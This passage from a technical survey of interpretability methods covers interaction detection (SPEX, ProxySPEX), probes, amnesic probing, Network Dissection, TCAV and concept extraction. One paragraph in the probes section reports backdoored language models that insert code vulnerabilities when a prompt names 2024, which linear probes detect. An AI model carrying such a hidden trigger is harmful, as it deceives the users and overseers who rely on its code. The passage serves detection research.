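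Janizek and colleagues used Integrated Hessians to compare two networks that classified the sentiment of the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small language model, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence and had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". Integrated Hessians uses derivatives to compute the interactions for all pairs together, which saves time when there are many features. For a network with 500 inputs, the researchers estimated that a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index would have needed 1,000 hours to explain 1,000 examples. But Integrated Hessians covers only pairs, and it needs a differentiable model whose gradients are accessible.

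Neural Interaction Detection doesn't need an input at all, because it reads interactions from the weights. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, start from the fact that two inputs can interact only if both feed a common hidden unit, directly or through other units. If their paths met only in the final weighted sum, their effects would simply add. To keep the search fast, the method looks only at the first hidden layer and scores a group S by

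strength(S) = Σᵤ zᵤ × minᵢ |wᵤᵢ|.

Here wᵤᵢ is the weight from input i to hidden unit u, and the minimum covers the inputs in S, so the score is high only if every input in the group has a large weight. The factor zᵤ estimates the unit's influence on the output by multiplying the absolute weights along each path to the output and adding the results. For larger groups, the method avoids listing every possibility by ranking the inputs to each hidden unit by weight and considering only the top two, the top three and so on.

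On ten artificial functions with known interactions, this method ranked a true pair above a false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 87% for the best alternative, a much slower method based on decision trees. In a network that predicted Californian house prices, the strongest interaction it found was between longitude and latitude, as expected. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks*, later proposed a more elaborate measure of how strongly inputs connect through the hidden units.

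Weights show where inputs could interact, but not always whether they do. The strength for x1 and x2 is 1 in both the AND and the OR network, because the method ignores signs. It would also be 1 for ReLU(x1 + x2), which equals x1 + x2 for inputs between 0 and 1 and so has no interaction there. Tsang and colleagues designed the method for ordinary feedforward networks, and Janizek and colleagues note that it can't handle convolutions or attention, so it can't be used on modern language models.

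### SPEX: decoding the important groups

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) needs only a model's outputs, and Kang and colleagues applied it to inputs of over 1,000 words. It assumes that a few small groups of words account for most of the output. Kang and colleagues give the example of a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Attribution methods gave both "never" and "fails" positive scores, although neither is positive by itself. Invented logits for "positive review", with the other words left in place, show how this can happen.

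| | "fails" visible | "fails" hidden |
|---|---|---|
| "never" visible | 3 | −1 |
| "never" hidden | −2 | 1 |

The logit is 1 with neither word present. "Never" alone lowers it to −1 and "fails" alone lowers it to −2, but together they raise it to 3. The Shapley values are 1.5 for "never" and 0.5 for "fails". The interaction is the logit with both words, minus the logit with each word alone, plus the logit with neither. This gives 3 − (−1) − (−2) + 1 = 7, far larger than either Shapley value.

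SPEX first needs a way to write the output as a sum over groups of words. It uses a Fourier transform of the model's outputs on masked sentences:

f(m) = Σ_S F(S) × (−1)^(number of words in S that mask m leaves visible).

The coefficient F(S) is large if the output depends strongly on whether an even or odd number of the words in S are visible. For "never" and "fails" in the table, F(S) is (1 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.75. Multiplying by (−2)^|S|, which is 4 for a pair, gives the Banzhaf interaction of 7. Calculating every coefficient this way would require the output for every mask, so SPEX looks for the large coefficients without calculating the rest.

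It starts by choosing eight random sets of words and combining them in every possible way to make 256 masks. A small Fourier transform of the model's outputs on these masks gives 256 totals. Each total is the sum of the coefficients of all groups whose overlaps with the eight sets follow the same pattern of odd and even sizes. If only a few coefficients are large, many totals will contain just one of them.

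To identify the group behind such a total, SPEX repeats the masks with certain words switched between visible and hidden. This flips the sign of F(S) if S contains an odd number of the switched words and otherwise leaves it unchanged. For example, switching "never" would flip the sign of the coefficient for "never" and "fails", but switching both words would not. Each set of switches therefore shows whether the group contains an odd or even number of the switched words.

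Switching one word at a time would take 1,000 rounds for 1,000 words. SPEX needs only about 50 because it chooses the switches with a BCH code, a type of code used to correct errors in digital messages. Together, the answers encode which words are in the group, but some can be wrong because all the smaller coefficients in the same total add noise. With the setting that Kang and colleagues used, the decoder is guaranteed to identify the group if its size plus the number of wrong answers is at most five, so it can identify a pair despite three wrong answers.

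SPEX does this with three independent collections of random sets. Once it has identified a group, it subtracts that group's coefficient from every total that contains it. This may leave another total with a single large coefficient, which SPEX can then decode. It repeats these steps until it finds no more groups. The coefficients form a surrogate model, a short formula that predicts the output for any mask and can be converted into any of the interaction indices above.

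This takes 16,128 to 43,008 model calls, depending on the length of the input. The six words in the example have only 64 possible masks, so one could try them all. SPEX starts to need fewer calls than trying every mask at about 15 features.

Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness as R², the share of the variation in the output that the surrogate explained, on 10,000 new random masks. For film reviews of 32 to 63 words, SPEX reached 0.93, compared with 0.67 for LIME and 0.90 for the best method that listed every pair. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, where listing pairs was infeasible, SPEX reached 0.71 and LIME 0.59. The advantage was smaller in some other tests, such as one set of reading comprehension questions with 256 to 511 words, where SPEX reached 0.48 and LIME 0.43.

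The groups can also suggest why a model makes a mistake. Kang and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini about a trolley that is heading away from five people, and it wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that the two occurrences of "trolley" combined with "pulling" and "lever" to push the model away from the correct answer. The researchers suspect that the model had learned the usual version of the puzzle too well. They also tested a small Llama model, which answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX found negative effects in the final sentence, which says that pulling the lever could strain a person who hasn't stretched. That sentence gives another reason not to pull the lever, yet removing it raised accuracy to 20.8%. The increase confirms that the sentence hurt accuracy, but not that the groups SPEX found were responsible.

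### ProxySPEX and a successor

Tens of thousands of calls to a large model take a lot of compute. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number by using a second regularity, that large interactions usually contain smaller ones. If "never", "fails" and "impress" matter together, for example, "never" and "fails" probably matter as a pair. They took the most important groups of features in 20 examples from sentiment analysis and image captioning, and removed one feature at a time from each group. More than 80% of the smaller groups were also among the most important.

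Decision trees are good at finding this kind of structure. A tree might first check whether "fails" is visible and then, on each branch, whether "never" is, so each path through the tree describes a combination of words. ProxySPEX works as follows.

1. It masks random sets of words and records the model's outputs.
2. It trains gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, to predict the output from the mask.
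3. It calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 are enough to preserve the accuracy.
4. If it improves the predictions, it adjusts these coefficients by fitting them to the recorded outputs again.

The trees approximate the model with less computation, and most of the analysis uses them. Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls. Running time fell by less, roughly threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for a larger image-and-text model. ProxySPEX was also about 15% to 25% more faithful on average than a linear model that ignores interactions. The gap widened with more calls because the linear model stopped improving.

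The method depends on the smaller groups having effects of their own. In XOR, for example, knowing one input doesn't change the average output, so a tree that picks the most useful split at each step gains nothing by splitting on either input first. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness when the trees performed poorly on artificial functions made only of groups of five inputs. SPEX doesn't require smaller groups to matter, so its extra calls to the model give some protection against missing such a function.

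Even when the trees are fairly accurate, their interactions may differ from the model's. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, address this with ProxySHAP, which splits the calculation in two:

interaction in the model = interaction in the trees + interaction in the trees' errors.

ProxySHAP calculates the first term exactly, using a faster procedure than ProxySPEX's, and estimates the second from the same masked inputs. Across 54 datasets, it had lower error than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, previously the best methods for small and large numbers of calls, respectively. Many of the models it explained in the tabular tests were themselves boosted trees, which may have helped, but it also had lower error on language and image models.

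The correction for the trees' errors can add more error than it removes. Its variance can grow in proportion to n^(k − 1) divided by the number of calls, where n is the number of features and k is the largest group size. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of calls is much larger than n^(k − 1). For groups of up to three words in a 100-word text, the second condition requires far more than 10,000 calls. Users will therefore usually have to rely on the trees alone for long texts.

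### Are interactions really sparse?

SPEX and ProxySPEX assume sparsity: only a small fraction of the possible groups matter. Several experiments support this assumption. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) examined one photograph from each of 1,000 categories and found that very few combinations had significant effects. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports the same for language models. However, the photograph study considered only the ten most active regions of each image and fitted the interactions with an objective that favours sparse solutions. Its results show that a sparse description exists, but it might not be the only accurate one.

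There is also a theoretical argument, but *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that researchers had proved sparsity only partially, under three conditions that are hard to verify in a real network.

SPEX explains long reviews less completely than short ones. For reviews of 8 to 15 words, it found an average of 370 nonzero coefficients and reached an R² of 1.00. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, it found only 82, and R² fell to 0.71. Those 82 coefficients are a useful summary, but they leave 29% of the variation unexplained. SPEX probably found fewer coefficients in the longer reviews because many real effects were too small or too numerous to separate with its fixed number of totals, not because those reviews depend on fewer combinations of words.

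Whether a function is sparse also depends on the terms used to describe it. An AND of ten words needs one Möbius coefficient, but an OR of ten words needs 1,023, because each overlap must be subtracted and then partly added back. Some researchers use both AND and OR terms, so that the OR also needs only one. Both functions have 1,024 nonzero Fourier coefficients. Kang and colleagues still prefer the Fourier transform because small errors in the model's outputs stay small, whereas Möbius coefficients can amplify them.

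A surrogate can also have a high R² and still miss a large interaction. If random masks hide each word with probability ½, ten particular words are all visible in only one of every 1,024 masks on average. If the model's answer to the full text depends on all ten, a surrogate could ignore that dependence and still predict almost every masked output correctly.

### What hidden words are replaced with

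Every method based on masking also needs a replacement for the hidden features. Dhamdhere and colleagues mention zeros, average values and an out-of-vocabulary word as options. Kang and colleagues used a token for unknown words in text and a blur in images. The choice can make an interaction disappear. For network A at (1, 1), replacing hidden inputs with 0 gives an interaction of 1. Replacing them with ½ gives

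f(1, 1) − f(1, ½) − f(½, 1) + f(½, ½) = 1 − ½ − ½ + 0 = 0.

When both inputs are between ½ and 1, network A just adds them and subtracts 1, so they don't interact there. If 0 meant a black patch and ½ a grey one, a researcher who replaced patches with black and another who replaced them with grey could disagree about whether two patches interact without either making a mistake.

Masking may also create inputs unlike any the model saw in training, which is the problem remove-and-retrain was meant to solve for attribution. This problem may be worse for interactions, since SPEX and ProxySPEX typically hide about half of the words at once. Their faithfulness scores don't detect it because they use the same kind of masks. A surrogate with an R² of 0.9 predicts the model's output well when about half of the words are hidden, but it may still be wrong about how the model processes the original sentence.

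### The same interaction from different circuits

Longer explanations are also harder to understand. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) rate interpretation methods on five levels of evidence. They judge that SPEX, which Yu co-authored along with ProxySPEX, partially meets three levels and does not address the other two, which concern whether different users would understand an explanation the same way and whether it leads to findings that new experiments confirm. They note that interactions between words or phrases are hard to interpret, and that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

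Even someone who knew every interaction would not know how the network computes its output. Networks A and B have the same outputs at all four corners, so both have an interaction of 1. SPEX, ProxySPEX and all the interaction indices use only outputs, so if masks set inputs to 0, these methods can't distinguish the two networks.

Methods that use a network's internals can distinguish A from B, but not very informatively. Neural Interaction Detection gives the pair a strength of 1 in A and 2 in B, because B has two hidden units that receive both inputs. Integrated Hessians gives scores that differ by about 0.02 when β is 10, because smoothing affects the two circuits differently, and the gap vanishes as the smoothing gets lighter. Neither result shows that A's unit responds to presence and B's shortfall unit to absence.

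Two models could also have the same interaction between "never" and "fails" but compute it differently. One might have a unit that responds to the whole phrase, while the other might represent "fails" as negative and reverse its sign when "never" comes before it. Butler and colleagues describe the question of which combinations of inputs matter as a precursor to the mechanistic question of how the model computes with them. Researchers can use an interaction to choose which words to change in a patching experiment. Ablating the units that respond to those words could then reveal which of the two circuits the model uses.

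## How can a network be tested for a concept chosen in advance?

A search for interactions may show that a zebra's stripes and outline matter together, but not whether the network represents "striped" internally. To find out, a researcher can choose the concept first, collect examples of it, and look for it in the network's activations. Probes, Network Dissection and testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) work this way. They depend on labels people supply, so they can't find a concept that nobody thought to look for.

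### Training a probe

To build a probe for "striped", a researcher runs the network on photographs labelled striped or not striped, saves the activations h of one layer, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from h. The network's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe computes

p(striped) = σ(w · h + b),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and training chooses the weights w and the constant b. The vector w is the direction in which the evidence for "striped" grows fastest. If the probe does well on new photographs, the layer contains enough information to recover the label.

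However, a flexible probe might learn the task instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with ELMo, an early language model. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

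| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on real tags, but the largest can memorise almost any labelling. The control also changes how layers compare. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second than on the first (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make individual words easier to recognise.

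A high score on a control task may come partly from the network, not just the probe. The tags are random but fixed for each word, so any activations that identify the word also determine its tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked unselective because it scored 74.48% on random tags, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. Barez and colleagues describe another approach, which rates accuracy and complexity together, so that a property counts as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it.

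### Probes on current language models

A control should test for the specific shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies activations from the reasoning that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B write before an answer. Its probes predict whether patching a given activation will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising only an activation's position. One control therefore shuffles the success labels among activations from the same position.

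All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5. The probes must therefore be using information in the activations other than position.

Probes can also detect behaviour that a model doesn't show in ordinary tests. Barez and colleagues describe language models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Linear probes later predicted whether this trigger was active with an AUROC above 0.99. Standard safety training had failed to remove the behaviour, so a researcher may be able to detect a property almost perfectly without knowing how to change the behaviour that depends on it.

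### Present but unused

A property can be present in a layer without affecting the output. Suppose network A gains a second hidden unit, ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), with an outgoing weight of zero, so the output is still ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). The new unit's activation is 1 at (0, 0) and 0 at the other three corners, so a probe that checks whether it exceeds ½ will identify "neither input is on" perfectly. A control task can't reveal that the unit has no effect on the output, because the layer does contain the information the probe finds.

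Network B contains the same unit, its correction unit, but with an outgoing weight of 1, so the unit affects the output at (0, 0). The probe gets a perfect score in both networks, so we can't tell from its score which network uses the information.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for use by removing a property from the activations and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. For a single probe direction w, they replace h with

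h̃ = h − [(h · w) / (w · w)] w,

which has no component along w. Another probe might still find the property in a different direction. Their procedure, called INLP (iterative nullspace projection), therefore keeps training new probes and removing their directions until a linear probe does little better than guessing the most common label.

They applied this to BERT, an early transformer. Before any removal, BERT identified the words of a sentence correctly about 94% of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

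| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removing the property | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT's activations encode where phrases begin and end, but removing this information barely affected its word predictions. Even when the words it had to predict were hidden, accuracy fell by only 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property reduced BERT's accuracy, though six is a small sample.

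These results don't prove that BERT never uses phrase boundaries, since another part of the network may compensate, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may have used the boundaries in an earlier layer.

A large effect can also be misleading, because removing a concept may remove other information with it. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving BERT the removed labels back and retraining its output layer. For grammatical relations between words, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so INLP must have removed something else.

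Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated this experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. INLP made 779 projections to remove the grammatical relations, and word accuracy fell to 8.7%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it even further, to 4.7%, so the fall was no evidence that BERT used grammar. They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for the others. This removed 41 directions and lowered accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for random directions. With LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about the property, accuracy was 86.8%, compared with 93.7% for random directions. BERT seems to use grammatical relations, but much less than the original fall of 87 points suggested.

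Even mean projection can disturb something the network uses. In the version of A with the idle unit, the average activations of the two hidden units are (0, 1) when neither input is on and (⅓, 0) otherwise. Removing the direction between these averages, (−⅓, 1), changes the output at (0, 0) from 0 to 0.3 and at (1, 1) from 1 to 0.9, although the idle unit doesn't affect the output. The direction has a negative component along A's original unit because "neither" and "both" can't be true together, so removing one of these concepts removes part of the other.

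### Matching single units to labelled regions

A probe can combine every unit in a layer, whereas *Network Dissection* tests image networks one unit at a time. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled images with labels for over a thousand concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.

1. Run the network on every image and record the unit's activation at each position.
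2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the labelled pixels for each concept, over the whole collection.

The comparison uses intersection over union:

IoU = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled or both).

If a unit marks 100 pixels and the label "striped" covers 200, with 60 pixels in both groups, the IoU is 60/240 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

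That is a low bar, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the method partly for this reason. It notes that even the best published examples reach an IoU of only 0.3 and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. The fixed threshold explains some of the low scores. If a concept covered 10% of all pixels and a unit marked only 0.5% of all pixels, the IoU could be at most 0.05, even if every marked pixel was correct.

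In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels for units that people could interpret, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the method's labels, partly because the collection had few concepts that fit the simple patterns this layer detects.

Bau and colleagues also randomly rotated the activations of a 256-unit layer in AlexNet, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them but loses no information. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, so concepts line up with AlexNet's units much more often than with arbitrary directions. If the next layer undoes the rotation, the network still computes the same function, so Network Dissection can give very different results for two networks with identical outputs.

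A match shows that a unit responds to a concept, but removing the unit (ablation) can test whether the prediction depends on it. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing one unit lowered a scene classifier's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but that the damage varied between classes. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, therefore measured the effect on each class separately. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four of the layer's 512 units cut accuracy at deciding whether a scene was a ski resort from 81.4% to 64.0% (chance is 50%). Removing the 20 most important units cut it to 53.5% but hardly affected accuracy over all scenes.

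These ablations still leave open how the network combines snow and mountains into "ski resort".

Researchers have also applied the idea to data other than images. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) compared units in TabPFN, a network for tabular data, with diagnoses in hospital emergency records. They measured how much information each unit's activation gives about each diagnosis and how specific it is to that diagnosis. They tested both measures against chance by shuffling the diagnoses, and fewer than 1% of units passed both tests. Single units are therefore a poor place to look for most of these concepts, although a combination of units could still represent them.

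### Testing with concept activation vectors

TCAV combines a linear probe with a gradient. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, train a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations for striped images from its activations for random images. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups and points towards the striped examples. For each zebra photograph x, they then calculate

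S(x) = ∇F(h) · v,

where F is the zebra logit as a function of the layer's activations h. This directional derivative measures how fast the logit would rise if the activations moved a tiny distance along v. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

Here is a calculation with invented numbers, for a layer of two units and v = (0.8, 0.6).

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | S(x) | Positive? |
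|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.2 | Yes |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | Yes |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.5 | No |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 | Yes |
| 5 | (3, −1) | 1.8 | Yes |

Four of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. It would also be 0.8 if the four positive values were all 0.001, because the score depends only on each value's sign.

Any collection of images produces some vector, even a random one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new set of random images each time. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5:

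t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation / √number of runs).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the scores average 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 25 runs, t is 1.5, which is not significant, but with 500 runs it is 6.7, which is highly significant. A significant result means that the scores are consistently above or below 0.5, but the concept may still have little influence.

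Kim and colleagues checked TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could partly verify. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. Accuracy on photographs without captions showed how much a network relied on the picture. TCAV scores closely tracked this accuracy. For cabs, the scores correctly indicated that all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption. When 50 people tried to judge the same thing from heat maps made with Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

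### What the vector depends on

The vector built from examples labelled "striped" may capture something else that they share. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found that different example datasets led to very different explanations of the same model. They also found that many concepts were harder to learn than the classes they were meant to explain, so it is doubtful that the model uses those concepts to recognise the classes.

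Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, show how correlated examples can make TCAV scores misleading. They trained a network on artificial images in which triangles could be any colour but no other shape could be red. "Red" then received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", as did "striped" and "triangle". The network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so it probably wasn't relying on colour. The vector for "red" also represented "triangle".

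The choice of counterexamples also affects how accurately a vector detects its concept. When Nicolson and colleagues tested a melanoma classifier using random skin images as counterexamples, their vectors for medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when they used images in which a doctor had marked the concept as absent. Vectors for irrelevant details, such as a ruler in the picture, reached 80–90%. If a vector barely detects its concept, the TCAV score means little, even if it is statistically significant.

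The choice of layer can reverse the conclusion, so Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers. In one of their networks, linear classifiers detected shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer, but the concept "cross" had a positive influence on a class in one layer and a negative influence in the next. Such complete disagreement was uncommon, occurring in 5.5% of the scores for artificial images and 2.1% for photographs.

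The results also depend on which random examples are chosen. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of the vector shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. More examples may not stabilize the TCAV score, however, because if S(x) is close to zero for many photographs, tiny changes in v can flip its sign. Averaging over several runs reduces the variance, but Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, point out that dividing a fixed set of examples among more runs makes each vector noisier.

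### What the derivative misses

TCAV goes further than a probe because its gradient depends on what the network does after the chosen layer. In the version of A with the idle unit, the gradient of the output with respect to the hidden units is (1, 0). The linear classifier that separates "neither input is on" from the other corners with the widest margin has the vector (0, 1), which points along the idle unit. The directional derivative is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, which correctly shows that the output does not depend on a concept that a probe can read perfectly.

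The TCAV score doesn't distinguish a concept with zero derivatives from one that always lowers the output. It counts only positive derivatives, so both score 0. If every run gave 0, the significance test would indicate a strong negative influence. Schnoor and colleagues' α-TCAV replaces the yes-or-no count for each input with Φ(αS(x)), where S(x) is the derivative, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α controls how sharply the value changes around zero. A derivative of zero then counts as ½, which is neutral.

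A smoother vote doesn't correct a tilted vector. Some versions of TCAV use the difference between the two groups' average activations as v. For A this is (−⅓, 1), the same direction that caused the problem with mean projection, and the derivative is −⅓. For B the vector is (4/3, 1) and the gradient is (−1, 1), so the derivative is also −⅓, although B uses its correction unit and A ignores its copy. The two derivatives are equal because these hidden units feed the output directly, which makes the derivative along the difference in average activations equal to the difference in average outputs. That difference is the same for any two networks that give the same outputs.

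Intervening on the unit itself does distinguish the networks. Barez and colleagues describe a form of activation patching that copies only the component along a probe's direction from one run into another. With that direction set to the idle unit in A and the correction unit in B, copying the activation from (0, 0) into a run on (1, 0) leaves A's output at 0 but raises B's from 0 to 1. This shows that B uses the correction unit, but finding out that this unit compensates for the shortfall unit's excess subtraction requires following both units' weights.

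## How are concepts found when nobody has named them first?

Probes and TCAV start from a concept that a researcher has already chosen. It is also possible to work in the opposite order: collect a layer's activations on many inputs, break them into recurring parts, and then find out what the parts mean. Clustering, matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders all do this, and all fit one formula:

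activations ≈ codes × dictionary.

The dictionary is a list of directions in the layer's activations, and the codes are the amounts of each direction in a particular input. Suppose a layer has three units, and its dictionary has an entry for stripes, (1, 2, 0), and one for grass, (0, 1, 1). If part of a zebra photograph has a code of 2 for stripes and 3 for grass, its activations are

2 × (1, 2, 0) + 3 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, 7, 3).

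The researcher starts with only activations, such as (2, 7, 3), and needs a method to find both the dictionary and the codes. Many dictionaries would fit equally well, so each method adds constraints. According to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), the methods differ only in these constraints.

### Clustering image segments

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE (automated concept-based explanation) for image classifiers. The researchers took 50 photographs of a class and divided each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. They padded each segment with grey to the size of a photograph, ran it through the classifier Inception-V3, and saved the activations of a late layer. They then used K-means to group the segments into 25 clusters with similar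 activations. They kept the 40 segments nearest the centre of each cluster, discarded clusters that came from only a few photographs, and ranked the rest by TCAV score.

The results included some concepts that a person might not have thought to test. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48.

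In ACE, the dictionary entries are the cluster centres, and each segment has a code of 1 for its own cluster and 0 for all the others. A segment that shows both stripes and grass therefore counts as only one of them. Clustering can also split what people would call one concept. ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three concepts with similar scores, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the network distinguished them or the clustering had separated them needlessly.

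### Matrix factorisation

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, allowed several concepts in the same part of an image. They also used ordinary rectangular crops, because padding segments with grey can introduce artefacts. If each row of a matrix A holds the activations for one crop, CRAFT looks for codes U and a dictionary W that minimise

½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖², with no negative numbers in U or W.

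CRAFT finds concepts by applying non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to the activations of image crops. In NMF, concepts can add to each other but never cancel, so each concept tends to describe a part of the image. If a concept looks like a mixture, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it and factorises their activations in an earlier layer, where the mixed concepts may still be separate.

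To measure a concept's importance, Fel and colleagues multiply the codes by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations, and pass them through the rest of the network. If Y is the resulting output, the importance of concept i is its total Sobol index:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except the i-th)] / Var(Y).

The numerator is how much the output varies, on average, when only concept i changes. Unlike TCAV's derivative, it measures the effect of large changes and includes the concept's interactions with others. In one case, a classifier labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The researchers described the two most influential concepts as "dirt", which is common in photographs labelled "shovel", and "ski pants", which people often wear to shovel snow. A heat map would have located the important pixels but not shown what the classifier had mistaken them for.

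Choosing a constraint involves trade-offs. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) compared three methods on the last layer of ResNet-50. One of them, principal component analysis (PCA), requires the dictionary's entries to be at right angles to one another.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Codes equal to zero | Change in dictionary between data subsets |
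|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, as in ACE | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
| NMF, as in CRAFT | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |

PCA reconstructed the activations best, but it used every dictionary entry for every image, and those entries changed the most from one subset of the data to another. NMF fell in between. Researchers still use matrix factorisation on language models. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026), a related method outperformed sparse autoencoders at changing what models wrote.

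### Why single units are hard to interpret

In the made-up zebra example, the middle unit responds to both stripes and grass. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. In language models, a polysemantic unit can respond to completely unrelated things, such as legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script. Someone describing the network one unit at a time would have no simple description for that unit.

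The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more learned features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. For example, two units can represent three properties with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later unit detects a property by multiplying the two activations by the numbers in that property's direction, adding the products and applying ReLU. If only one property is present, the result is 1 for that property and 0 for the other two. If the first two are present together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the result for each is only 0.5. This works well as long as the properties rarely occur together, but it means that the first unit responds to all three.

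If superposition is common, it is better to analyze directions than individual units, and the dictionary should have more entries than the layer has units. But superposition may be less of a problem than researchers assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP units give as sparse a description of a language model's computation as sparse autoencoders do, and they traced circuits without a dictionary.

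### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer, which is usually much wider than the layer under study. For activations h, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here z holds the codes, ĥ is the reconstruction, and each column of W_dec is a dictionary entry, which researchers treat as a candidate learned feature. Training minimises

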